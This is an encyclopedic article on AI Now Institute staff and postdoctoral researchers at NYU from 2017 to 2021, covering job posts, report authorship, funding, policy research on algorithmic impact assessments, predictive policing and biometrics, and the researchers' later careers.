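# AI Now Institute research staff and postdoctoral researchers at New York University, 2017 to 2021

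## The institute at New York University and its research posts

The AI Now Institute is a research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. It opened at New York University (NYU) in November 2017 and became independent in mid-2022. Nineteen people signed the annual reports it published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and others worked there without signing any of them.

The AI Now name predates the institute. In July 2016, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker co-chaired the first AI Now Symposium with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, and the National Economic Council. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) traces the annual series back to that meeting. The report came out in October 2017, a few weeks before the institute formally existed.

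NYU celebrated the launch on 15 November. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, both founders had just joined the faculty of the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at Tandon, the university's engineering school. Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker was also the founder and head of Google's Open Research group. Six parts of NYU backed the institute: Tandon, the Stern School of Business, the School of Law, the Center for Data Science, the Steinhardt School of Culture, Education, and Human Development, and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined as a partner. The advisory board included California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and NAACP Legal Defense Fund head Sherrilyn Ifill.

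The institute's research agenda had four areas: labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. The first three had already been themes of the 2017 report, where they covered software that monitors and manages workers, skewed training data in hiring tools, and the risk scores that help US judges decide on bail. The report's fourth theme was ethics and governance, which safety and critical infrastructure had replaced by the time the institute launched. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) still included the new area a year later.

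### The posts

Job advertisements are the best evidence of what people at AI Now did day to day. They survive for postdoctoral researchers, graduate research assistants and one designer, but none has turned up for the more senior posts.

Sarah Myers West was already a postdoctoral researcher at AI Now in late 2018, when she sent the advertisement for the next intake to a mailing list of internet researchers. *AI Now Is Hiring Postdoctoral Researchers; Apply By November 27* offered two or three posts, described as lasting two years but running from September 2019 to the end of June 2021. The institute wanted one of the recruits to work on AI, gender and race. Applicants could come from any discipline but had to have received their doctorates between 2017 and August 2019. Recruits would divide their time between their own research, joint projects and the institute's programmes and events, and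 would have a budget for fieldwork and conferences. Teaching was optional, and the ideal candidate would enjoy mentoring junior researchers.

The following autumn, AI Now Institute's *Postdoc Researcher* (2019) advertised one or two more places, running from September 2020 to August 2022, on much the same terms. Its sample research topics no longer included "bias and fairness in algorithmic systems", which had headed the earlier list. The new list began with the construction of training data and, further down, added the political economy of the AI industry and the way healthcare practitioners deal with algorithmic systems. The change is consistent with the 2018 report, which had urged researchers to look beyond mathematical definitions of fairness.

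Graduate research assistants were students who worked part-time, 15 to 25 hours a week in summer and 12 to 20 in term. In spring 2019 the institute sought three, at first only from NYU and then from any university. AI Now Institute's *Graduate Research Assistant Positions Available at AINow* describes them working directly with Crawford and Whittaker on literature reviews, archival research and ethnographic interviews, as well as taking notes at meetings, copyediting drafts and checking citations. AI Now Institute's *Job Opportunity*, which covered 2020 and the academic year 2020–2021, describes a more layered arrangement, with assistants working under "senior members of our team" and some attached to one of two programmes. These were Data Genesis, which studied how the data behind machine learning systems shapes their biases and limits, and Gender, Race, Power and AI, led by Joy Rankin.

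Rankin's programme is also the clearest sign that a research lead ran a line of research with its own assistants. Slightly more is known about the policy director's job, from a copy of a LinkedIn entry held by LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organisations. The copy, titled *Director of Policy Research*, gives a start date of April 2018 and describes the job as designing and coordinating the institute's research strategies on law, policy and civil rights. The entry lists six months in the post, so the copy must date from around autumn 2018.

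AI Now used the title "technology fellow" for technically trained researchers who worked on its policy and research projects. No advertisement describes the duties. Affiliated professors, by contrast, already had positions elsewhere in the university. The 2018 report lists Jason Schultz under both AI Now and the NYU School of Law, and he is its only author with a second NYU affiliation.

The AI Now Institute also advertised a post outside academic research. Its undated *Job Opportunity* sought a "critical designer" with at least five years' professional experience to turn the Data Genesis findings into visualisations. The job was full-time for two years, renewable, with health coverage and retirement benefits through NYU. Like the other advertisements, this one gave no salary.

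### Names on the annual reports

The job advertisements name almost none of the people who held the posts, and the annual reports list their authors without job titles. The three author lists still show how quickly the institute grew. Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues' *AI Now 2019 Report* (2019) has sixteen authors, four times as many as the 2017 report.

| Authors | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
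| Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | yes | yes | yes |
| Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo | yes | – | – |
| Roel Dobbe, Genevieve Fried, Elizabeth Kaziunas, Varoon Mathur, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz, Sarah Myers West | – | yes | yes |
| Oscar Schwartz | – | yes | – |
| Amba Kak | – | website citation only | yes |
| Theodora Dryer, Ben Green, Erin McElroy, Andrea Nill Sánchez, Deborah Raji, Joy Lisi Rankin | – | – | yes |
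| **Number of authors** | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| **Research assistants credited** | none | 2 (Alex Campolo, Gretchen Krueger) | 2 |

Nine of the ten people who wrote the 2018 report also worked on the 2019 report, so the author list grew with little turnover.

Author lists are weak evidence of employment, and the 2017 report's list is especially weak. Only the two founders have "AI Now" beside their names, while Campolo and Sanfilippo are listed simply under New York University. Campolo is listed a year later as a research assistant at the institute, which makes a staff connection in 2017 plausible, but Sanfilippo has no such second entry. The 2017 report's two editors, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, were affiliated with other institutions and do not belong in a count of staff.

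The later lists have different gaps. Each shows only who was at the institute at the end of a year, so a person who came in February and left in October could be missed. The lists don't give start dates or indicate whether someone worked full-time or a few hours a week. People whose work went into other publications may not appear either. Dillon Reisman, who belonged to the institute's law and policy side, is on none of the three lists.

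Sources disagree on whether Amba Kak was an author of the 2018 report. The original PDF lists ten authors, not including Kak. The institute's website recommends citing the same work as Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues' *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), with Kak as one of eleven authors. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a watchdog site critical of left-leaning groups, cites Kak's LinkedIn page and the institute's website and dates her arrival to September 2019, nine months after the report came out. InfluenceWatch is unreliable on dates (it gives 2007 as the year the institute formed), but here its date is consistent with the PDF.

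The most likely explanation is a clerical error. The website's 2018 and 2019 citations both list names in alphabetical order, except that Kak comes after Kaziunas instead of before. The shared mistake suggests that somebody made the 2018 citation by cutting down the 2019 one and left Kak's name in. Nothing confirms this, but the PDF from the time is more reliable, and it indicates that Kak was not an author in 2018.

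This method does not work after December 2019, because the series has no later author list to compare. The advertisements show that AI Now planned to take on one or two postdoctoral researchers in September 2020 and more graduate assistants through the 2020–2021 academic year, but not whether anyone filled those positions. Evidence about people who arrived in 2020 and 2021 has to come from their CVs, later employers and the title pages of individual publications.

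In spring 2019 Whittaker was the institute's executive director and Crawford was its director of research. The AI Now Institute later announced on its X account that Whittaker would lead it as faculty director, alongside Mariah Peebles as managing director. The surviving copy of that announcement has no date.

### Who paid, and the break with NYU

No public source links a particular grant to a particular post. InfluenceWatch, drawing on the institute's website as of June 2024, lists its past supporters as the MacArthur Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Microsoft Research and DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014. It does not give the size of their grants. The only available figure is from the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest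 technology projects, which records $1.5 million in 2017 from Luminate, a funder set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The directory lists this grant twice with the same date and amount, so the second entry may well be a duplicate.

The founders' jobs were a second link to industry, which they disclosed. The title pages for 2017 and 2018 list Whittaker under Google Open Research as well as AI Now, and Crawford under Microsoft Research. Whittaker's tie to Google ended during the NYU period. A press quotation that the institute reposted as *Critics raise alarm over Big Tech's most powerful tools* describes her as a former Google engineer who "now heads" AI Now at NYU.

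In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, cited these links in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, an article in The Intercept arguing that technology companies had paid for academic work on AI ethics to prevent binding law. Ochigame separates three possible outcomes for a technology such as facial recognition: no legal regulation, mild regulation that asks for technical adjustments, and law that restricts or bans its use. Ochigame argues that companies can accept the first two, and that most well-funded research on "ethical AI" favoured them. The article mentions AI Now in a single clause, as an institute co-founded by a Microsoft researcher and partly funded by Microsoft, Google and DeepMind.

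The charge is largely right about money and affiliation, and AI Now's own disclosures support most of it. (The past funders that InfluenceWatch took from AI Now's website include DeepMind but not Google by name.) It is a poor description of the content of AI Now's work. Ochigame's detailed evidence concerns other bodies, mainly the Media Lab and the Partnership on AI, a group founded by five large technology companies. By Ochigame's own test, AI Now was nearer the restrictive end. In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues called for stringent regulation of facial recognition and for communities to have the right to reject it. They wanted companies that sell software to governments to waive trade secrecy so that outsiders could audit it. Their report also gave prominent space to Google's work on a Pentagon drone programme and to the Microsoft employees who objected to their company's contract with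 the immigration authorities, although both companies' names appeared on its title page. Some of the recommendations were milder, such as external ethics boards for AI companies, but the report as a whole is hard to read as an argument for self-regulation.

A funder can also influence which questions go unasked, and a list of published recommendations would not reveal that. The AI Now Institute has a stated policy that covers this. It says on its website that it does not let funders or host institutions, "past or present", dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. It adds that its current grants generally support its broad goals and are not tied to specific projects. This general statement dates from after the NYU years and does not directly address Ochigame's article.

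By mid-2022 the institute was operating independently of NYU and had changed its funding rules to exclude corporate donors, including technology companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had appointed Kak and West as advisers in November 2021. The institute gives no reason on its website for separating from NYU. In 2024 it was not yet a separate legal entity but a fiscally sponsored project of Aspiration, a technology nonprofit that received and administered its money. It has since become a nonprofit in its own right.

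## Law and policy research: Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Dillon Reisman

Richardson, Schultz and Reisman studied how US government agencies use software to make decisions about people. At least one of them worked on each of AI Now's main legal publications of 2018 and 2019. Richardson directed policy research. Schultz was a law professor who also led the institute's law and policy area. Reisman was an engineer who later became a civil rights lawyer.

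### Posts and dates

Richardson's dates are the most certain. She was Director of Policy Research from April 2018 to October 2020, according to her current CV. The start date matches the LinkedIn entry that LittleSis copied, and the same job title appears on the first page of *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), a law review article by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford. She came directly from the ACLU's New York affiliate, where she had spent three years drafting legislation and lobbying on surveillance, privacy and other civil rights issues. Before that she worked at the Center for HIV Law and Policy and, just after law school, spent three months at Facebook reviewing government requests for user data. In an older CV, she describes leading research teams at AI Now and giving technical help to officials and legal advocates. She began a visiting post at Rutgers Law School in August 2020, while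 still at AI Now.

The same first page lists Schultz as a professor of clinical law at NYU and AI Now's "Law & Policy Area Lead". An undated NYU biography gives almost the same title and adds that he directed the university's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, where students represent clients. Neither page gives a start or end date for the AI Now role, but he was writing for the institute by April 2018, and his title was in print by May 2019. According to the Engelberg Center's *Jason M. Schultz*, he spent the 2016–2017 academic year on leave at OSTP, so he returned to NYU shortly before the institute opened. He had already written with Crawford. The publication list in socialscience.international's *Jason Schultz* includes their 2014 article on big data and due process, the legal principle that government must treat people fairly when it makes decisions about them.

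Reisman had a computer science degree from Princeton. Lawfare's *Dillon Reisman*, an undated biography from before his AI Now post, describes him as a former engineer on Google's privacy team who was collaborating with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Sources disagree on his AI Now title. The ACLU's page for his article of 10 April 2018 calls him a technology fellow, while the ACLU of New Jersey, his present employer, calls him a former research engineer. The ACLU page is better evidence because it dates from his time at AI Now.

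No source gives the dates of his fellowship, but his later career suggests when it ended. He joined the ACLU of New Jersey in 2021 after earning a law degree at NYU. The degree normally takes three years, so he probably started classes in autumn 2018. That would explain why the December 2018 annual report does not list him as an author.

### The impact assessment framework

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker (2018) proposed a public review of automated decision systems (software that makes or guides decisions about people) before a government agency starts using them. They published the report on 9 April and thanked Richardson for help with drafting and editing, so she was involved in her first days in the job or even earlier.

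Their model was the environmental impact statement, in which US federal agencies evaluate how a proposed action would affect the environment. Before deciding to use a system, an agency would do four things, in this order:

1. Publish its own definition of "automated decision system".
2. Disclose each system it had or planned to acquire, with its purpose, its reach, the rules for using it and the timetable.
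3. Assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how it would deal with them.
4. Publish a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system was running.

The definition matters because an agency could avoid the other steps by defining its software out of scope. The authors wanted wording that would leave out a word processor's spell-checker but cover software that assigns children to schools. It also had to cover predictive policing, which uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. European data protection law was only a partial guide because its definition of profiling is about individuals, and some policing software makes forecasts about places. An agency would have to publish its definition even if it believed it had no such systems, so that outsiders could judge whether the wording was reasonable.

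The agency would review its own system first. Outside researchers would start examining it after deployment, perhaps within six months, and would keep monitoring it. In many cases they could work from the inputs, the outputs and a simple description of the algorithm, without the source code, though the authors expected agencies to hand over training data or records of past decisions for many systems. A public log would show who had access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers, and the findings would be public. The authors preferred this to relying on a person's right to an explanation of their own case, because some harms show up only across a group. They noted that explaining one stop under New York's stop-and-frisk policy would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men.

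Members of the public could comment on the agency's disclosures before it committed to using a system. They could later go to an oversight body or to court if the agency had hidden a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping claim of trade secrecy or assessed the harms badly, and then refused to correct the problem. Such a challenge was meant to be able to stop an agency from using a harmful system. Agencies would repeat the assessment regularly, for example every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge.

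The framework was meant to prevent arrangements like the one in New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the city's police without charge. Because the software was free, the arrangement was less visible to the city council, so the framework would apply to donated and grant-funded systems as well as purchases. The city let the contract lapse after a journalist exposed the arrangement in 2018.

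The framework's main weakness is how much it relies on the agency, which would write both the definition and the first assessment of a system it presumably wants. Outside scrutiny is the remedy, but it costs money. The paper concedes that unpaid auditing could become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggests that legislation could pay for auditors or an independent oversight office. The right to go to court would also require a law, and a government could easily adopt the assessments without that right.

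Reisman and colleagues themselves warned that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". Canada adopted the general idea early, and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 scholarly paper, describes the country's requirements for government agencies as a "checklist-style version". That format does not prove that the Canadian assessments fail, but a checklist is quite different from a process that lets the public block a system.

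### Dirty Data, Bad Predictions

New Orleans was also one of the case studies in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, which the *New York University Law Review* published in May 2019. Richardson and colleagues examined whether police departments with documented records of unlawful conduct had supplied the data for predictive policing software. "Dirty data" usually means missing or wrong entries in data mining, but they extended the term to records shaped by corrupt, biased or illegal policing, such as arrests based on planted evidence and crime statistics that officers had manipulated.

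They identified thirteen jurisdictions where the development or use of predictive policing overlapped in time with official evidence of police misconduct, mostly from government investigations and court-monitored settlements. They then compared the dates of the misconduct with what public documents revealed about the software and its data.

In nine of the thirteen, data from the period of unlawful policing was available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive. An appendix marks Baltimore, Ferguson, Maricopa County and Milwaukee as unclear, which leaves Boston, Chicago, Miami, New Orleans, New York, Newark, Philadelphia, Seattle and Suffolk County. (The introduction counts Maricopa among the nine, so the sorting is not quite consistent.)

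The nine cases vary in strength. Seattle's software drew on crime data going back to 2008, including data from 2009 to 2011, a period in which the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force. But excessive force does not obviously distort a record of where burglaries happened, and the Justice Department made no formal finding of racial bias there, though it had serious concerns. The evidence of a system in Suffolk County came from media reports, and the researchers could not identify the vendor.

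Chicago is the strongest case. The Justice Department examined police records from 2011 to 2016 and found unconstitutional force, poor data collection and unlawful conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. A separate ACLU report found that many street stops in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful. During those years, starting in 2012, the police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being the victim or the perpetrator of a shooting.

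Most of the factors behind the score came from arrest records, including arrests for drugs, weapons and violent offences, whether or not they led to convictions. Unlawful arrests could therefore raise a person's score. The version released in 2017 after a freedom of information lawsuit covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Black men under thirty in Chicago had a score. An evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that an early version had not reduced gun violence. People on the list were 50% more likely than similar people off it to have at least one recorded street stop in the following year. The authors worried about this kind of loop, in which a prediction sends police to the same people and produces more records about them.

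Outside analysts found that more than a third of the people on the Chicago list had never been arrested or been victims of a crime, and that almost 70% of this group had high-risk scores. This fits the argument badly, because biased arrests cannot explain the scores of people with no arrests. The authors also cite newspaper reporting that the list contained people whom the police had arrested and fingerprinted. They treat the analysts' finding as a rebuttal of the official account of the list, but do not explain why people without arrests scored so highly.

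The researchers could not show what the software did with the data, because they had no access to the systems and ran no tests on them. They acknowledge that secrecy made it hard to "draw a straight line" from a department's records to its predictions. Even in Chicago, where the inputs were known, they did not measure how much unlawful arrests changed anyone's score. For New Orleans, they accept that the match between the people Palantir's system identified and the people police had targeted could have other explanations. They selected only departments already in legal trouble, so nine out of thirteen is not an estimate for American policing in general.

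The study does establish a gap in the legal remedies. None of the settlements it reviewed restricted later use of the data from the unlawful period, so a department could reform its street stops under a judge's supervision and still feed the old records into new software. The study proposed that future agreements restrict or forbid this, a recommendation that holds up even if the workings of a particular program are unknown.

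The study also reached the press. In *LAPD to Scrap Some Crime Data Programs After Criticism*, a news item reposted by the AI Now Institute, Richardson comments on the findings of a separate review. Los Angeles was not one of the study's thirteen jurisdictions, and the item is better evidence that the study drew attention than that it influenced the police department's decision.

### Advocates, courts and New York City

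Richardson and Reisman also wrote the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (October 2018), a guide for people trying to find out what software their governments were using. It answers common questions, lists research and gives advice on advocacy strategies. It also describes systems used in areas such as public benefits, health, criminal justice and education, and the legal concerns they raise.

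Richardson, Schultz and Vincent Southerland wrote two reports called *Litigating Algorithms*, dated September 2018 and September 2019, on legal challenges to governments' use of algorithms. Richardson also co-organised a workshop of the same name at NYU in June of both years.

Lawsuits could give researchers information about undisclosed systems. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* describes the case of Kentrell Hickerson, who was convicted in New Orleans and sought a new trial because prosecutors had not disclosed the Palantir system's analysis of him and of related gang activity. US prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. In March 2018 a judge allowed him to pursue the challenge, and Richardson and colleagues write that the hearings gave "a rare glimpse" of a system that the city had kept from the public.

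Schultz and Crawford took up a related constitutional question in "AI Systems as State Actors", published in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2019. In US law, a state actor is a person or body whose conduct counts as the government's own. The Constitution's protections of individual rights mostly bind only state actors, so when a private company's software helps make a public decision, it matters whether the company counts as one.

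In December 2019 AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report (an unofficial counterpart to an official body's work) on New York City's task force on automated decision systems. Richardson edited it. She had followed the subject since she worked at the ACLU's New York affiliate, and had attended a workshop about the task force in May 2018.

In 2020 Richardson and Amba Kak wrote two opinion articles, one of them on police intelligence databases. Richardson also co-wrote a chapter on face surveillance in schools for the institute's *Regulating Biometrics* that year. Richardson and Kak's law review article "Suspect Development Systems: Databasing Marginality and Enforcing Discipline" appeared in 2022, after Richardson had left AI Now and moved into government.

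### Later careers

Richardson stayed at Rutgers until July 2021 and was also a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation. That July she became an assistant professor of law and political science at Northeastern University and immediately took leave to join OSTP as senior policy adviser for data and democracy. In February 2022 she moved to the FTC, three months after it appointed Kak and West. She was attorney adviser to the agency's chair, Lina Khan, according to Northeastern Law Magazine's *Richardson Moves from White House to FTC*. Her work included rulemaking, policy statements and finding leads for investigations.

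Richardson left the FTC for Mastercard in April 2023. As senior counsel for artificial intelligence, she reviewed the company's AI products, negotiated contract terms and dealt with regulators on its behalf. Her staff page at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI still lists that job, but her CV gives an end date of December 2025. Since March 2026 she has been senior adviser for technology and innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office, part of the city government whose task force she had earlier examined as an outsider. She also lists continuing posts at Northeastern and Worcester Polytechnic Institute.

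Schultz was global head of AI policy at Canva, a design software company, for part of 2024 and 2025. In an August interview, *Jason Schultz On Generative AI in Legal Education*, Singh (2026) introduces him as a professor at NYU, director of its technology law clinic and co-director of the Engelberg Center, which studies innovation law. Singh does not list his AI Now role.

Reisman's later work is the closest of the three to what he did at the institute. He joined the ACLU of New Jersey on a Skadden Fellowship, which funds new lawyers in public interest work. Skadden Fellowships (2022) credits him with creating the organization's Automated Injustice Project, which investigated the state's use of AI in decisions such as who qualifies for health care and who stays in jail before trial. He is now a staff attorney at the ACLU of New Jersey.

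On 24 June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must tell defendants when an investigation used facial recognition (EPIC, *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use*, 2026). The ACLU of New Jersey took part as a friend of the court, according to The Jersey Vindicator, and Reisman issued its statement welcoming the decision. The ruling applies once there is a criminal case, much later than the disclosure before purchase that Reisman proposed in 2018.

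## Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West: from staff researchers to directors

Kak and West, two researchers from the NYU period, now run AI Now. At NYU, West was lead author on a study of discrimination in the AI industry. Kak edited a comparison of laws on biometric systems, which identify or classify people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints.

### Posts and dates

West joined before Kak. InfluenceWatch, citing West's LinkedIn page, says she started in August 2018 and has been co-executive director, her present title, since then. The title cannot be right for that date, because she signed a December 2018 email announcing that year's annual report, by Whittaker and colleagues, as a postdoctoral researcher. She had a doctorate from the University of Southern California's school of communication and journalism. By November 2021 she was a research scholar. No source gives the date of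 the change, but if her postdoctoral position lasted two years, like the ones AI Now advertised, it would have ended around August 2020.

Kak joined AI Now at a more senior level, as a director, in September 2019. She had studied law in India and taken two master's degrees at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. According to AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*, she had advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and then worked on global policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

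Sources give her title differently. Biometric Update's *Compendium of biometric case studies with a focus on laws published* listed her as "Director of Global Strategy and Programs" in September 2020, and the same trade publication used "Director of Global Policy and Programmes" in June 2021. The FTC called her "Director of Global Policy" in November 2021. These look like loose versions of one job title rather than a series of promotions.

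### Discriminating Systems

*Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) argued that the biases in the AI industry's products and its poor record of employing women and people of colour are "two versions of the same problem". The report came out in April, after a year-long pilot study that relied heavily on existing research.

They used existing figures from the research firm Element AI, the AI Index (an annual collection of statistics on the field), the magazine WIRED and the companies' own diversity reports.

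| Group | Share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women among authors at 21 leading AI conferences | 18% | Element AI |
| Men among AI professors | more than 80% | AI Index |
| Women among Facebook's AI research staff | 15% | WIRED |
| Women among Google's AI research staff | 10% | WIRED |
| Black employees in Google's whole workforce | 2.5% | Google |
| Black employees in Facebook's and Microsoft's whole workforces | 4% each | Facebook, Microsoft |

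The figures on race are weaker evidence about AI than the figures on women because they cover all employees, not just AI researchers. For the research community, West and colleagues had only an anecdote: the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. West and colleagues found no data on transgender workers.

The World Economic Forum had put women's share of the AI workforce higher, at 22%. West and colleagues distrusted that number because it was based on LinkedIn profiles, with gender guessed from first names. They did not explain how Element AI determined the gender of its conference authors, so it is hard to say which estimate is better.

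The companies' reports were also incomplete. Google's 2016 analysis found no significant difference in pay between men and women, but left out 11% of employees, including everyone ranked above vice president.

The argument that links staffing to products is more ambitious, and the evidence for it is mixed. The main example is an experimental Amazon tool that ranked job applicants by comparing them with people the company had already hired. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of candidates from all-women's colleges. Engineers changed it to treat those terms neutrally, but Amazon still could not be sure that the tool was free of bias against women and eventually dropped it.

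This is good evidence that a company's past hiring can influence its software, because the tool was trained on the hiring record. It is not evidence that the make-up of the engineering team caused the bias, since a team of women working from the same records could easily have built the same tool, though they might have spotted the problem sooner.

Some of the other examples involve biased data from outside the technology industry, which more diverse companies would also have inherited. Black people appear in only 7% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 photographs of faces. West and colleagues trace this to the news media of the early 2000s, which supplied the pictures and mostly showed white men in positions of celebrity and power. They also cite work by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford on police data, including arrest records, where the bias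 came from the police.

Diversity might matter more to whether anybody checks systems for bias. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, for which they had to build a more balanced set of photographs, and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Two women of colour also found similar errors in Amazon's Rekognition software, and Amazon then tried to discredit their research. These cases are suggestive, but a proper test would compare products made by teams of different composition, and the chapter on the link between workforces and AI systems cites no such comparison.

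West and colleagues call the relationship a "feedback loop", which requires that biased products also affect who works in the industry. Hiring software could do that, and so could job advertising. One study they cite found that Facebook showed advertisements for lumber jobs disproportionately to white men and supermarket cashier jobs to women, without the advertisers intending it. However, nobody had measured an effect on the staffing of AI companies, so the loop is a reasonable hypothesis with decent evidence for only part of it.

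The practical recommendations mostly do not depend on the loop being real. Eight of the twelve concern the workplace, starting with publishing pay, including bonuses and shares, by race and gender. The other four concern AI systems and include independent auditing and an assessment of whether some systems should exist at all. West and her colleagues supported that assessment with a separate argument, that making face recognition work equally well on everyone could leave Black people worse off if the police use it.

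They also attacked the industry's usual excuse, a "pipeline" shortage of qualified candidates. Facebook's chief diversity officer blamed the education system in 2016, but that year 91 large technology companies based in Silicon Valley hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook did. Facebook could evidently have done better with the candidates available, although the comparison does not prove that there is no shortage.

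### Regulating Biometrics

Kak's main project of the NYU period was *Regulating Biometrics* (Kak, 2020), in which face recognition was also the most prominent technology. She collected eight case studies by academics, advocates and policy specialists and added two chapters of her own.

| Place or body | Law, policy or practice | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Identity-Matching Services Bill | Jake Goldenfein, Monique Mann |
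| India | Aadhaar, the national identity project | Nayantara Ranganathan |
| European Union | Regulation of biometric data | Els Kindt |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Its own biometric policy | Ben Hayes, Massimo Marelli |
| United Kingdom | Police use of live facial recognition | Peter Fussey, Daragh Murray |
| United States | Types of legislation on face recognition | Jameson Spivack, Clare Garvie |
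| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act | Woodrow Hartzog |
| United States | A community's response to face surveillance in schools | Stefanie Coyle, Rashida Richardson |

Illinois requires private companies to get people's written consent before collecting their biometric data, and companies that don't face lawsuits. The European Union's general data protection law treats biometric data as a sensitive category with stricter rules. The Red Cross set limits on itself to keep biometric data out of central databases. Australia's bill, by contrast, would have given the government a legal basis for matching people's identities.

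In her introduction, Kak disputes the idea that biometric systems spread because they work. She argues that governments and companies promote them by claiming that a bodily trait identifies one person accurately and reliably over time, and that people then accept this claim as proof of broader benefits such as security and efficient public services. Meanwhile, photographs of faces had become easy to collect. Clearview AI, a US start-up, had taken three billion labelled photographs of faces from the web without consent, and a Polish company, PimEyes, had built a face search engine from 900 million.

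Kak was at law school in India when the country introduced Aadhaar in 2009, according to *Potential solutions?* (2020), a blog post that reproduces the opening of an MIT Technology Review article. The project set out to collect fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from every resident. Kak remembered that stories of devastating consequences soon began to spread, some of them about manual labourers. Manual work can wear down a person's fingerprints until a scanner no longer recognises them, and someone whose food ration depends on a match may then go without it. This contradicts the claim that a bodily trait stays reliable over time, and it affects poor people most.

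The law also came late. India's parliament did not pass an Aadhaar Act until 2016. Two years later the Supreme Court let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down a provision that had let private companies demand it. By then most of the population had enrolled. A court can restrict the use of such a large database, but undoing the collection is much harder. That is a good reason for the kind of disclosure before purchase that Reisman and colleagues proposed in 2018.

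Kak concluded that biometric surveillance is not inevitable. Campaigners in many countries had begun to ask whether the systems were necessary at all, and she expected wide-ranging legislation within a few years. She left open whether such laws should cover software that infers something other than identity, such as emotion or personality. A law that covered only identification would miss those products, many of which rest on discredited science.

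The collection is less global than its subtitle, *Global Approaches and Urgent Questions*, implies. Three of the eight cases are American, and none is from Africa, Latin America or China. Its acknowledgements are useful, though, because they partly make up for the missing 2020 annual report. Kak thanks Whittaker, West, Alejandro Calcaño, Theodora Dryer, Varoon Mathur and Deborah Raji as colleagues, which places all of them at or close to the institute in September 2020.

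### A New AI Lexicon

Kak's next project, in January 2021, was *A New AI Lexicon*, a call for short essays that questioned the standard vocabulary of AI criticism, including words such as "fairness" and "transparency". She and Noopur Raval, a colleague at AI Now, wanted more attention to caste, race and gender outside Western countries. They signed the call, with assistance from Calcaño, and offered contributors editorial support. They also wrote the essay that introduced the series, and West's name is on neither the call nor the essay. It is fair to treat Kak and Raval as the series' editors, although neither page uses the word.

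### The FTC appointments

On 19 November 2021 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, announced that three people from AI Now would advise the agency (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers*, 2021). Whittaker, the institute's faculty director, became senior adviser on AI to the chair, and Kak and West became senior advisers on AI. The FTC said they would belong to an "informal AI Strategy Group" working with the agency's technologists and policy experts.

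Kak and West were probably unpaid. Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* quotes revised job descriptions for both of them from August 2022, and the wording closely matches an FTC letter, signed by Khan, about the agency's unpaid consultants and experts. According to the letter, the duties of this group included writing memos, helping to plan information sessions for staff, summarising technical research for teams working on cases and questioning engineers at companies the agency was pursuing. Members of the group could see confidential information when their duties required it, after signing nondisclosure agreements, but could not decide policy or manage staff.

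Little is public about what Kak or West did individually. Fox News found that the FTC had credited people from AI Now for help with at least two posts on its website and one report to Congress.

Khan wrote the letter in reply to criticism. An August 2022 audit found that the FTC lacked a comprehensive system of controls over its unpaid experts and did not recruit them uniformly or transparently, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022) reports that the agency began using unpaid experts under the Trump administration and that Khan expanded the practice.

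Eight Republican senators then wrote to Khan to ask why the agency had put 14 unpaid consultants in its policy planning office when federal rules reserve policy decisions for government officials (Office of Senator Lee, 2022). Khan answered that only nine of the 14 were unpaid consultants or experts, and that the others were mostly staff on loan from other federal agencies. She said that the consultants advised the agency but did not make decisions, that FTC managers supervised them, and that ethics officials had checked each one for conflicts of interest.

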